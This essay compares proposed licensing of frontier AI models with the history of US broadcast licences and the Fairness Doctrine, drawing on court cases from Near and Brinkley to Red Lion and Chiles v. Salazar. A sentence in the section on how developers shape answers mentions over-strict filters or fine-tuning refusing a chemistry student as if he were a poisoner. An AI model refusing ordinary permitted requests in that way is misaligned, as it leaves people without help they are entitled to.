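# AI licensing and viewpoint control: what the history of broadcast licences shows

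## When a licence condition becomes control of viewpoint

In the United States, a radio or television station needs a federal licence to broadcast. The Federal Radio Commission issued these licences from 1927 until 1934, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has issued them since. Congress told both bodies to grant and renew licences according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity", known as the public interest standard. A licence condition is something the holder must do to get, keep or renew official permission to operate. Over the years the commissions imposed various conditions, some of them about what stations aired. American newspapers need no such permission, and the courts have justified the difference mainly by spectrum scarcity, the argument that more people want frequencies than there are frequencies available.

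Some writers on AI now want a comparable permission for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe a scheme in which the government could hold back a model's training, the release of its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone needs to run a copy) or access to it through an API, which lets outside software send it requests. They base the scheme on aircraft certification, drug approval and the licensing of nuclear reactors. Unlike aircraft, drugs and reactors, chatbots answer questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Broadcasting is the closer precedent in that respect, because the people who controlled broadcast licences often cared about what stations aired.

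### What a licence adds to an ordinary law

An ordinary law forbids an act and leaves someone to prove a breach afterwards, whereas a licence requires permission beforehand. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why that difference matters for speech in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988), a dispute about newspaper vending boxes. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, Ohio, let publishers put the boxes on public property only with a yearly permit from the mayor. The mayor had to state a reason for any refusal, but the ordinance did not say what counted as a reason, and it allowed any further terms the mayor deemed "necessary and reasonable". The publisher of the *Plain Dealer* challenged the ordinance as written, without ever applying for a permit, and won by four votes to three.

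The majority began with the fact that permission comes before the speech, so the speaker has something to lose before saying a word. A newspaper that depends on single-copy sales and has an application on the mayor's desk has good reason to endorse the mayor at the next election, or at least to soften its criticism, even if nobody in city hall asks it to. A judge cannot undo this self-censorship, because the official has taken no action for the judge to set aside.

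Regular renewal increases the danger, because a licensor who deals with the same applicant every year can get a fair idea of next year's articles from last year's, without reading them in advance. The holder knows this, and if renewal is refused, may find it impossible to prove that an old editorial was the reason. The majority also thought that an office whose whole job is to license expression tends to acquire a censor's habits. Building permits carry much less of this danger. A town might refuse an unpopular paper a permit for a new printing plant, but a court can compare that decision with how the town treats bakers and dentists.

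The three dissenters reasoned that a city which could ban the boxes outright should not face a challenge to its permit rules until it had misused them. The majority answered with two cases from the 1940s about vans with loudspeakers. Under those cases, a city could ban all the vans but could not let the chief of police choose which ones might play, because a total ban affects the official's friends and critics alike, while a discretionary permit might not. The same answer would apply to AI if courts find a model closely enough tied to expression, which is unsettled. In that case, even if Congress could forbid the release of a whole class of models, it would not follow that an official could let only favoured developers release them.

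The U.S. Supreme Court did not condemn yearly licensing as such. It required neutral criteria, fixed in the text of the law, in a binding interpretation or in settled practice, and refused to presume that the mayor would act in good faith without them. It also noted that the mayor could satisfy the ordinance by saying that a permit was "not in the public interest". That wording is uncomfortably close to the broadcast standard, although decades of FCC rules and court rulings have given the broadcast phrase more content than Lakewood's ordinance ever had. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, doubt that this content was ever firm enough. They argue that the standard gave officials and a station's private enemies leverage over political speech. They wrote as critics of plans to extend the standard to the internet, and all four of their historical cases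 involve abuse, so their essay is better evidence that the standard could be abused than of how often it was.

### The legal terms

The First Amendment bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech", but courts review some rules much more strictly than others. How strictly depends mostly on whether a rule is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered sign rules in Gilbert, Arizona. The town allowed an election sign of up to 32 square feet to stand for weeks, but a sign giving directions to a church service could measure no more than six square feet and had to come down within an hour of the service. The Court held that the rules were content-based because the limits depended on what a sign said, even if the town had nothing against the church.

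Viewpoint discrimination, in which the government treats speech differently according to the opinion it expresses, is the most suspect form of content-based rule. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while expressly allowing them to support it. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor whose therapy consists only of talk, sued. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint. Colorado had argued that it was regulating treatment, not speech. The majority held that calling the speech treatment did not decide the question. It added that licensing laws have traditionally tested professionals' qualifications, and that this power does not include a right to dictate their opinions. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, thought that a state must be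 able to regulate medical care even when the care consists of words.

Justice Kagan's separate opinion in the case, joined by Justice Sotomayor, bears more directly on AI. They agreed with the result but said that a law which singled out a subject without taking sides on it would raise a harder question, because courts have often relaxed the test where they saw no real risk of officials suppressing ideas. Many plausible licence conditions for AI would be like this. For example, a rule about how chatbots respond to talk of suicide singles out a subject but need not favour any opinion.

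Strict scrutiny, the severe test, generally applies to content-based rules. The government must prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive means would serve it. Gilbert failed because ideological signs, which it treated generously, did as much harm to traffic safety and the town's appearance as the church's signs did. Intermediate scrutiny, the milder test, applies to rules aimed at something other than the message, such as a limit on the volume of concerts in a public park. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), the government then needs an important interest and a rule not substantially broader than necessary, and rules on the time, place or manner of speech must also leave people ample other ways to communicate. Many rules survive intermediate scrutiny, but few survive strict scrutiny.

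A prior restraint bans speech before it takes place or requires official permission for it. The original example is the English system of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, under which the state decided who could print and what they could print. Courts presume prior restraints invalid but do not always strike them down. The Congressional Research Service notes that where an official has wide discretion over content, judges may require the government to go promptly to court and justify the restraint.

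Retaliation is official punishment for protected speech, as when a sheriff brings charges against a man because the man criticised him. Informal pressure, or jawboning, is when officials use threats or hints to change speech without issuing a formal order. In the 1950s and 1960s a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors to say that certain titles were unsuitable for the young. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and sent its lists to the police, who then visited the distributors. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship in 1963, although no one had banned a book.

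These two wrongs often occur together, and an official can use a lawful power to commit both. Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, investigated insurers over policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group. According to the NRA's complaint, she told one insurer that it could escape liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) recounts how all nine Supreme Court justices let the NRA's claim go forward, even though two of the insurers had admitted selling illegal cover. Vullo was free to condemn the NRA, but she could not use the state's power to punish its advocacy. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes the opinion's principle that an official cannot do indirectly what the law bars her from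 doing directly. Because the case was at an early stage, the justices took the allegations as true and did not decide whether they were.

Courts separate persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Regulatory power weighs heavily, because a company that would ignore a remark from a senator would take it more seriously from the official who signs its licence renewal.

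### How developers shape a model's answers

A broadcaster controls speech by choosing programmes, while a model's developer controls it earlier and less directly, at several points. A licence condition could apply at any of them.

The work starts with training data. Developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text from books, websites and computer code, and adjust its weights until it predicts well how a passage will continue. They discard spam and duplicates, decide how much of each language to include, and may remove material they think dangerous, such as detailed work on pathogens. These choices affect what the model knows and how it tends to put things, though the effect of any single choice is hard to trace.

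The raw model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. People write example answers, and people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The training then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. The result depends heavily on the instructions given to the raters. If those instructions rank an answer that lays out both sides of the abortion debate above one that takes a position, the finished model will tend to lay out both sides.

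Many of those instructions come from written guidelines. A developer may write a long document on how its model should handle medical advice, insults or contested politics, and use it both to guide raters and as training material. Each conversation also comes with a shorter text, the system prompt, which users usually cannot see. It includes such things as the date, the model's name and the tone it should take. Developers can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model.

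Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check the user's request or the draft reply and stop the exchange when it falls into a forbidden category. A refusal can come from a filter or from fine-tuning, and the user often cannot tell which. If either is too strict, a chemistry student gets the same refusal as a poisoner.

The important difference from broadcasting is that official pressure on a chatbot is harder to notice. Listeners to a radio station all heard the same programme and could notice when a critic vanished from the schedule. A chatbot gives each user a separate answer, so a new line in the system prompt or in the raters' instructions can alter millions of answers on one topic without any one user having grounds to suspect it.

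### Four kinds of AI condition

A capability condition concerns what a model can do. For example, before releasing a model, a developer might have to show that it cannot give a novice working help with a nerve agent. Conditions of this kind come closest to an example the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Chiles* of a law that does not call for strict scrutiny, a general ban on outdoor fires that also stops a protester from burning a flag. The comparison is imperfect because a language model acts by producing text, and someone has to choose the prompts that test its capabilities and the way to grade its replies.

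A safety-procedure condition concerns how the developer works. The law might require the developer to keep the weights on secured computers, or to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough to train or release. Mark and Scher would want such a case before development starts. A condition of this kind doesn't involve opinions unless its wording is vague. A requirement to test the model for "harmful answers" depends on who defines harm, unlike a requirement to test it for break-ins to its servers.

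Disclosure conditions require a developer to give the government or the public information, for example by publishing its safety test results or reporting serious accidents within a fixed number of days. They do not require changes to the model, but a developer that must publish a political bias score will probably train its model to score well.

An output condition concerns what the model says. Conditions on accuracy, forbidden topics and political balance all belong here. A neutral example would be a duty to give the correct date of an election or send the user to the election office. But output conditions are also where a licence can most easily turn into control of opinion, including through demands that sound purely factual. The majority in *Chiles* pointed out that American psychiatry's official manual of 1952 listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. A law of that period against "substandard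 care" could have silenced the counsellors who disagreed. An accuracy condition tied to expert consensus would carry the same risk on any question the experts later turn out to have got wrong, though for the date of an election the risk is practically nil.

### Five questions to put to a licence

The same licence condition can be harmless under one licensing system and a means of controlling viewpoint under another. Five questions help tell these cases apart, and they apply to a chatbot now as well as to a radio station in 1931.

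Five questions help show whether a licence condition has become control of viewpoint. The first is who decides, because a single official who answers to a president or a mayor faces different pressures from a court or a commission with members from both parties. The second is what standard applies, because a looser standard makes it easier to find a respectable reason for a decision afterwards. The third is how much leverage the decision-maker has, which includes everything the holder stands to lose, such as pending mergers, contracts and investigations that have nothing to do with the speech. The fourth is whether a preference for some opinions is on record, in a speech, a letter, a memo or a pattern of decisions. Many systems have a right of appeal on paper, so the fifth is who actually stopped or reversed the pressure, and how long that took.

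Lakewood's newspaper boxes and New York's insurers give quite different answers.

| | Lakewood's permits | New York's insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The mayor, with an appeal to the city council | The state superintendent of financial services |
| Standard | Whatever the mayor deemed "necessary and reasonable" | Detailed insurance law, and letters urging firms to weigh "reputational risks" |
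| Leverage | A permit that ran out every year | Investigations, fines, referral for prosecution and, allegedly, an offer to overlook other infractions |
| Preference on record | None | Alleged remarks about gun control at a meeting with an insurer |
| Check that worked | A lawsuit, before the paper had applied for a permit | A lawsuit, which took about six years to win the right to proceed |

The *Plain Dealer* could win without evidence of bias because the ordinance put no limits on the mayor's discretion. New York's insurance law did have limits and, on its face, had nothing to do with gun politics, so the NRA's case depended on what the superintendent had allegedly said in a private meeting.

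## The first radio licences and the stations that lost them, 1927–1943

The first American radio licences gave officials very little control. Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 with ships and telegraph operators in mind, years before stations began broadcasting to the public. Anyone who transmitted across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the equipment. But Congress wrote the operating rules into the Act, which left the Secretary little discretion, and the rulings reprinted in *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1968) narrowed it further.

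In 1923 a federal appeals court held that Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, could not refuse a licence to any applicant who met the Act's terms, though he could pick the wavelength likely to cause the least interference. A dispute with the Zenith Radio Corporation then showed that he could not enforce the terms of a licence either. Zenith's licence let it broadcast only on Thursdays from ten to midnight, and only when General Electric's station in Denver did not want the time. Zenith broadcast at other times and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926 a federal judge in Illinois ruled for the company. He held that Congress had not let the Secretary add rules of his own, and he asked what standard could have guided Hoover in dividing the time between Zenith and General Electric. The U.S. Supreme Court later raised the same objection to Lakewood's newspaper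 permits.

In July the Acting Attorney General, William Donovan, advised Hoover that he had no general power to fix broadcasters' wavelengths, hours or transmitting power, or to limit how long their licences lasted. The next day Hoover gave up trying to regulate the stations and asked them to regulate themselves. Almost 200 new stations opened before the following February, on whatever frequencies they liked, while existing stations changed frequency and raised their power. In its first report the Federal Radio Commission (1927) described a "chaotic condition", with 732 stations to place on 89 wavelengths, or about eight to each.

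### A standard and a ban on censorship

Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created the FRC. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to the same party. A broadcasting licence lasted three years at most. Applicants had to waive any claim to own a frequency and satisfy the commission that a licence would meet the public interest standard. Kahn notes that Congress borrowed the phrase from public utility law, where officials used it to decide such things as whether a district needed another railway line. The judge in the Zenith case had asked for a standard, and Congress supplied one but did not define it.

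Section 29 of the Act denied the commission "the power of censorship" and forbade any licence condition that interfered with free speech by radio. The same section banned obscene, indecent and profane language on the air, so Congress evidently did not see every rule about content as censorship. Another section, the origin of the equal-time rule, required a station that gave time to one candidate for office to offer equal opportunities to rival candidates.

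The public interest standard and the ban on censorship were hard to apply together. Commissioners had little besides programmes to show them which station served the public, but comparing programmes came close to censorship. Officials were also inclined to watch radio more closely than print. In an address to the 1924 radio conference, which the U.S. Department of Commerce published, the speaker called radio a public utility and said that people could keep harmful printed matter out of the home, but that "we must double-guard the radio".

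### How an engineering task became a judgement of programmes

Engineers could work out how many stations would fit on the dial, but not which ones to license. When two applicants for one frequency both had enough money and a good transmitter, the commission chose between them based on what they broadcast.

The Federal Radio Commission (1929) explained its approach in its third annual report, which covered the Great Lakes case, a dispute over frequencies and hours among stations in the Chicago area. It said that a good station served the whole public with a mixture of music, religion, education, news and discussion, and gave opposing views fair play on public questions. It called a station that existed to spread one group's doctrine a "propaganda station", but said that it did not mean the term as an insult. The commission argued that the dial had no room for every school of thought to have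 its own station, so a licence for one gave that group an unfair advantage over the others. It concluded that a general station should win when the two kinds competed for a frequency. The federal appeals court changed the outcome on other grounds in *Great Lakes Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1930), but the policy survived.

The policy was neutral on paper, because it counted against socialists and evangelists alike, but in practice it favoured opinions that the commission did not recognise as opinions. The commission saw no doctrine in a commercial station that sold soap between dance bands, but it did see one in a trade union's station. WCFL, which belonged to the Chicago Federation of Labor, and WEVD, which belonged to the Socialist Party, both came up for renewal in 1929. *Making the Fairness Doctrine Great Again* (Hazlett, 2018) reports that the commission cut their power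 and hours. Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control* adds that WEVD ended up sharing most of its broadcast week with commercial stations.

Critics of broadcast regulation disagree about how far the commission succeeded. Hazlett thinks it ended the stations' radical voices. Samples and Matzko think public campaigns, with supporters such as the philosopher John Dewey, at least partly defeated it. Both accounts can be right, since the stations kept their licences but lost airtime and, if Hazlett is correct, became more cautious about what they broadcast.

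A 1933 decision is better evidence that the commission preferred particular opinions. The commission took a frequency from two Chicago stations, WIBO and WPCC, and gave it to WJKS in Gary, Indiana, partly to spread stations more evenly across the country. Samples and Matzko report that another reason was WJKS's programmes for immigrants, which stressed loyalty to the nation and taught "American ideals". The commission was openly rewarding a message, though few people would object to such programmes.

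### John Brinkley's medical question box

John Brinkley ran a hospital in Milford, Kansas, where he had become famous for implanting goat glands in men as a cure for infertility. His station, KFKB, was among the most popular in the country. Three times a day, he spent half an hour reading out letters from people he had never met, diagnosing their illnesses and prescribing remedies by number. Druggists in his Brinkley Pharmaceutical Association sold the remedies and paid a fee on many of the sales. In his broadcast of 1 April 1930, he prescribed for 44 people and told all but ten to buy his own preparations. The association and the hospital supplied about nine-tenths of the station's income that spring.

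The FRC refused to renew the licence in June 1930. It found that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health, and that Brinkley ran the station purely in his own interest. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in February 1931. It reasoned that the commission had to consider the quality of a station's service because frequencies were limited, and that past conduct was the best guide to future service. The court held that this was not censorship because nobody had examined Brinkley's broadcasts in advance.

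Two procedural rules also worked against Brinkley. An applicant for renewal had to prove that a new licence would serve the public, so the commission did not have to prove that Brinkley had broken a law. Congress had just amended the Act to make the commission's findings of fact almost final on appeal.

The result is easy to defend on its facts, since Brinkley was selling medicine to sick people without examining them. The problem is that the court's reasoning was much broader than those facts. It could have ruled only on dangerous medical practice, but it also said, echoing the Great Lakes policy, that the dial had no room for "every business or school of thought". That gave the commission a precedent it could use against stations that had nothing to do with medicine.

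### Robert Shuler and the contrast with Near v. Minnesota

The commission used it within the year. Robert Shuler was a Methodist minister in Los Angeles whose church held the licence for station KGEF. He accused the district attorney, Asa Keyes, of protecting the businessmen behind a huge oil-share fraud. Keyes left office, and a court later convicted him of taking a bribe. Shuler also attacked the city prosecutor, Lloyd Nix, who was forced out as well, and Mayor George Cryer, who decided not to run again. Cryer sued Shuler for defamation, and the jury found for Shuler.

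These opponents got another chance when KGEF's licence came up for renewal. According to Samples and Matzko, the FRC had always held such hearings in Washington, with its own examiner questioning the witnesses. This time it sat in Los Angeles and let the complainant's lawyers, including Nix, run the case. About ninety witnesses testified. The examiner still recommended renewal, because Shuler's talks took up only about three of the station's 23 weekly hours and the rest went largely to groups such as the Boy Scouts. The commission overruled him and closed the station in November 1931. Louis Caldwell represented Shuler in the appeal (*Counsel Asks Writ Of Supreme Court In Shuler Appeal*, Broadcasting, 1931). Caldwell had been the commission's general counsel, according to his byline in *Three Years of Federal Radio Commission* (Caldwell, 1930).

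The appeals court's opinion in *Trinity Methodist Church*, issued in November 1932, listed Shuler's two convictions for contempt of court over his comments on trials, his bitter attacks on Catholics and his slighting remarks about Jews. Shuler had also announced that he held damaging information about an unnamed prominent man and would reveal it unless someone contributed $100. Several people paid. The court held against him that he could offer no proof for many of his accusations, but also that his broadcasts might "inspire political distrust and civic discord". Distrust of Keyes was justified, and exposing him was arguably the most useful thing the station did.

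The court repeated its reasoning from the Brinkley case. It said Shuler had been free to speak, nobody had checked his scripts, and the commission had looked at his record only when he asked for a new licence. He could go on criticising officials, the court held, but he had no right to use a public frequency to do it. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1933.

A newspaper publisher had just won on very similar facts. Jay Near's *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly, accused the police chief of working with gangsters, in viciously antisemitic language. A judge shut it down under a Minnesota law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" papers and barred Near from publishing another paper of that kind. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the order by five votes to four. The majority held that people Near had libelled could sue him, but that closing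 a paper because of its past issues was a prior restraint on its future ones.

The judges in Shuler's case cited *Near* and agreed with its general principle, but they distinguished between stopping future speech and judging past speech. Both cases involved both, since Minnesota had acted on what Near had already published, and the loss of its licence silenced KGEF from then on. Shuler could still preach or print pamphlets, but Near could also have made speeches. The difference was that Shuler needed official permission to use his medium and Near did not, so any justification for the loss of KGEF has to come from the case for licensing radio at all.

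### Mayflower and the end of station editorials

The FCC inherited these powers in 1934 and soon showed that it could change what stations aired without closing any of them. In 1939 the Mayflower Broadcasting Corporation applied to take over the frequency of WAAB, a Boston station whose licence was up for renewal. The FCC rejected the application because Mayflower had misled it and lacked the money. But the hearing revealed that in 1937 and 1938 WAAB had broadcast editorials that backed candidates and took sides in public disputes.

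In January 1941 the FCC held that a station with a scarce frequency had to present all sides of important questions fairly and could not promote its owner's views. "The broadcaster cannot be an advocate," it wrote. WAAB kept its licence only after the head of its parent company swore that the editorials had stopped in 1938 and would not return. When a commissioner asked at the hearing whether the FCC could rely on these statements, the company's lawyer replied that there were no reservations of any kind. The commission added that it would take the old editorials into account if it ever reviewed the station again.

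The Mayflower rule favoured no opinion, since it forbade station owners to argue for either lower or higher taxes. But it was still content-based, and it barred them from something every Boston newspaper publisher could do daily. It also shows how little force a licensor needs to restrict speech. WAAB never lost a day on the air, yet Kahn notes that the ruling effectively discouraged broadcast editorials throughout the country until 1949.

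### NBC v. United States and the scarcity argument

The U.S. Supreme Court first fully addressed the constitutional question in a case about business contracts. By the end of 1938 the stations affiliated with the national networks used more than 97 per cent of the country's night-time broadcasting power. Many had contracts barring them from carrying another network's programmes. In 1939 the Mutual network held the rights to baseball's World Series and offered it to stations nationwide, but NBC and CBS invoked their contracts, and listeners in many areas could not hear the games. In 1941 the FCC adopted rules against such contracts. It did not license networks, so it announced that it would refuse a licence to any station that signed one.

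The networks sued, arguing among other things that the rules violated the First Amendment, and lost by five votes to two in *NBC v. United States* (1943). Justice Frankfurter's answer to the First Amendment claim, written for the majority, is the classic statement of the scarcity argument.

1. Stations that use the same frequency in the same area drown each other out. Of the months before the 1927 Act, Frankfurter wrote: "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard."
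2. More people want to broadcast than there are usable frequencies, so some of them must go without.
3. Somebody has to choose who goes without, and Congress gave that task to the commission.
4. Competing applicants may be equally sound in money and engineering, so the commission must also compare the service that each would give the public.
5. Nobody has a constitutional right to use a frequency without a licence, so a refusal on public interest grounds does not deny free speech.

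Frankfurter concluded that the Act required the commission to supervise radio traffic and also gave it the burden of "determining the composition of that traffic".

He also set a limit, writing that Congress had not authorised the FCC to choose applicants by "their political, economic or social views", and that if it had, the issue "would be wholly different". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats the case as the reason broadcasters still depend on the FCC's goodwill. It quotes the sentence about traffic without mentioning the limit, which makes the decision look more permissive than it was. But the limit had little practical force in 1943. The network rules concerned contracts, so the justices did not have to decide when comparing service becomes comparing opinions, and they left the Shuler ruling in place.

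Justice Murphy, who dissented with Justice Roberts, accepted that government had to ration frequencies, but he objected that the FCC had turned its power over individual stations into power over an industry that Congress had never told it to regulate. He pointed to Europe, where governments had made radio a tool of propaganda, as a reason to read the Act narrowly. Once a company needs a licence, the licensor can use it to regulate that company's business partners too. This concern applies even if the network rules were good policy, as they may well have been.

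### Coase's objection and the replies

The economist Ronald Coase made the best-known attack on this argument in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. He accepted that frequencies were scarce, but pointed out that land, steel and newsprint are scarce too, and nobody concludes that a government commission should decide which newspapers deserve paper. Sellers ordinarily allocate scarce goods by price, without needing to know what buyers plan to say with them.

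Coase also explained the chaos of 1926 differently. He argued that stations interfered with each other because nobody could own a frequency and keep others off it, and that farming would collapse in the same way if anyone could plant or trample any field. He proposed that the government define rights to broadcast on a given frequency, at a given place and strength, sell them to the highest bidders and let the owners resell them. Courts would deal with interference much as they do with trespass. When he put the idea to the FCC in person, a commissioner asked whether it was a joke.

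If Coase is right, the argument in *NBC* fails at its third step. Somebody must go without a frequency, but a market could decide who, and then no official would need to compare programmes. The history gives him some support. Congress ruled out ownership before it tried anything else, with a resolution of December 1926 that made applicants waive any right to a wavelength. Free licences also made the shortage worse, since more people will ask for something valuable when it is free. Reason goes further and claims that the supply of frequencies has no real limit, because engineers can always divide the dial more finely. That is an overstatement, since finer divisions reduce sound quality or require better receivers, and Coase's argument did not depend on it.

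In 1952 Dallas Smythe, a former chief economist of the FCC, opposed an earlier proposal to auction frequencies. He thought it absurd that police forces and other public services should have to outbid entertainers for them. Coase later replied that these services already paid market prices for land, vehicles and labour. Other defenders of public control objected that advertisers pay for commercial broadcasting, so the highest bid would show what an audience was worth to advertisers, not what listeners wanted to hear. This is a sound point about programme quality, but commercial stations depended on advertising under the licensing system too.

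A more technical reply was that radio waves cross property lines, and their reach changes with the weather and the time of day. One new transmitter can affect thousands of listeners, who cannot all bargain with its owner. Coase recognised that regulation may work better where a great many people are affected. But this justifies rules on power, location and frequency, not the examination of a minister's sermons. Frankfurter thought that enforcing such technical rules, like a traffic officer, was too small a role for the commission.

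Fairness is a stronger objection to auctions, because they give the best frequencies to the rich, but licensing did not do much better. Samples and Matzko find that the FRC tended to favour well-funded network affiliates over independent stations. By 1938, NBC and CBS together held 18 of the most powerful and desirable licences in the country.

The strongest argument for imposing duties on broadcasters is that the public owns the airwaves and may ask for something in return for lending them free of charge, such as time for candidates or local news. It does not depend on scarcity, and Coase's argument does not refute it, since a government could sell frequencies and still attach such duties to the sale. But public ownership does not permit favouritism, as the ruling on newspaper boxes on Lakewood's public property showed.

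Neither the scarcity argument nor Coase's proposal for a market won outright. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on scarcity again in 1969, when it upheld the Fairness Doctrine in *Red Lion*. Extending that argument to AI would require finding something as limited as radio frequencies were in 1927. Congress authorised auctions for some uses of the spectrum in 1993, and in 1997 it told the FCC to auction most new commercial broadcasting licences. The winners pay a market price, as Coase proposed, but their licences still carry public interest duties and a renewal date.

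## The Fairness Doctrine and the Red Lion decision, 1949–1974

In 1947 the FCC ordered hearings on whether to keep the Mayflower ban on station editorials, and in the spring of 1948 it heard 49 witnesses. In its report of June 1949, *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, it let owners broadcast editorials again if their stations met two duties. A station had to give a reasonable share of its time to public issues that mattered in its community. It also had to give its audience a reasonable chance to hear opposing views on those issues. These duties became known as the Fairness Doctrine.

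The doctrine left stations a good deal of freedom to choose the issues, the form of the programmes and the speakers. The FCC rejected a stricter version that would have required a station to line up every side before discussing a subject, because one side could then veto the discussion by staying away. It also rejected a looser version that only forbade stations to turn opponents away, because it thought balance was unlikely unless the station went looking for the other side.

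The FCC had a sensible reason to change its mind about editorials. An owner could already slant a station's output by hiring commentators who agreed with him, so a ban on signed editorials mostly hid his influence. The FCC argued in its report that the public had "less to fear from the open partisan than from the covert propagandist". The new policy sought fairness by letting other people answer the owner, rather than by silencing him as Mayflower had. Owners still could not suppress or distort the basic facts of a dispute.

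Commissioner Jones agreed that owners could editorialise but objected to almost everything else. He thought the Mayflower rule had violated the First Amendment, and that the FCC should admit this instead of granting conditional permission. He also thought that a duty to be fair was too vague to guide anyone. It was unclear, for example, whether a station had to give opponents free time or could charge them, whether it owed them time if another local station had already aired their view, and whether they could reply with a song or a play. He wanted the FCC to settle such questions case by case.

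### Free time, personal attacks and cigarettes

Congress gave the doctrine some support in 1959, when it exempted genuine news programmes from the equal-time rule but added that stations must still "afford reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views". In 1963 the FCC answered Jones's question about money in a ruling on the Cullman Broadcasting Company. If a station had aired one side of a controversial issue and could find no sponsor for the other, it had to provide the time free. This made controversy more expensive than dance music, because a station that sold half an hour to one side might have to give a similar amount to the other.

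The FCC had meanwhile developed a stricter duty for personal attacks, which it wrote into rules in 1967. The rules applied when someone attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group during a discussion of a controversial public issue. Within a week, the station had to tell the target when the attack had aired, send a script, tape or accurate summary, and offer a reasonable opportunity to reply. The FCC exempted genuine newscasts, attacks on foreign public figures and attacks by candidates on each other. A companion rule covered editorials for or against a candidate. Within 24 hours, or sooner if election day was near, the station had to send a tape and an offer of reply time to any candidate it had opposed and to the rivals of any candidate it had endorsed.

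Under the general doctrine, a station could choose who would put the other side, or put it itself. The 1967 rules removed that choice.

The FCC also stretched the doctrine to advertising. According to Kahn, it did so in a June 1967 letter to WCBS-TV in New York. The FCC treated cigarette commercials as one side of a controversial issue because they showed smokers as healthy, lively and popular, even though they made no argument about public policy. Stations that ran the commercials therefore had to give significant time to the case against smoking. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968, and Congress later banned cigarette advertising from radio and television.

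### From the listener to the FCC

The FCC relied on complaints rather than monitoring programmes for balance. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described the process in *American Security Council Education Foundation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979). A dissatisfied listener first had to write to the station. If the station put the matter right or gave a convincing explanation, the complaint went no further.

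A listener who was still unhappy could then complain to the FCC, which required specific evidence rather than a general charge of bias. The listener had to name the station and the particular controversial issue, give the date and time of the programme, and explain why they believed the station had presented only one side. They also had to say whether the station had offered, or planned to offer, time for other views. Since the other side might have appeared on a different day, the listener needed to know the station's output fairly well. In 1969 the FCC defended these requirements, arguing that vague accusations would otherwise force stations to produce recordings of all their news and discussion programmes.

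The FCC asked the station for an answer only if the complaint passed this test. It then considered whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, a standard that allowed choices the commissioners would not have made. If the station failed this standard, the FCC usually told it to give the neglected side more airtime.

In fiscal year 1973 the FCC received about 2,400 complaints and asked stations to respond to 94 of them, or 4 per cent. The figure suggests that officials used the doctrine sparingly, but it leaves out complaints that stations settled quietly to keep the FCC away and programmes that stations never made. Each station that received a letter also depended on the FCC to renew its licence. WXUR, in Pennsylvania, was the first station to lose its licence over the doctrine. According to a chronology in *Fairness Doctrine*, a file of the White House Office of Telecommunications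 Policy, an appeals court upheld the loss in 1972, but only because the station had misrepresented its programme plans.

### Billy James Hargis and Fred Cook

The case that tested the doctrine began on 27 November 1964, about three weeks after Barry Goldwater lost the presidential election, when WGCB, a small station in Pennsylvania, broadcast a fifteen-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis, an anti-communist preacher. Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book called *Goldwater—Extremist on the Right*. He said that a New York newspaper had fired Cook for making a false charge against a city official, that Cook had then written for a magazine that championed communist causes, and that he had written the book to "smear and destroy Barry Goldwater".

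Cook, whose complaint was part of a Democratic Party operation against right-wing radio, demanded free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ruled that WGCB should have sent him a tape, transcript or summary of the attack and had to give him the time even if he would not pay. The ruling did not depend on whether Hargis was right. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the argument, the station's lawyer told the justices that the FCC and the lower court had treated the truth of the broadcast as immaterial. This kept officials from judging the facts, but it also meant that a station had to give reply time even to the target of an accurate exposé.

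The appeals court in Washington upheld the order. Another appeals court struck down the 1967 rules in a suit by an association of broadcast news directors. The U.S. Supreme Court took the two cases together and, in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), upheld both the order and the rules without dissent.

### Why listeners came first

Justice White, who wrote the opinion, first dealt with the claim that Congress had never authorised the doctrine. The phrase "public interest" did little to settle that question by itself, but he took the 1959 amendment to show that Congress accepted that the phrase already included a duty to air both sides.

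On the First Amendment, he drew a new conclusion from the scarcity argument that the Court had adopted in 1943. He reasoned that licence holders have no better constitutional claim to a frequency than the people the government turned away, so the government may require them to share it. The government could have divided every frequency among several speakers by the hour or the day, and making a station give up some airtime after a personal attack was a milder way of sharing.

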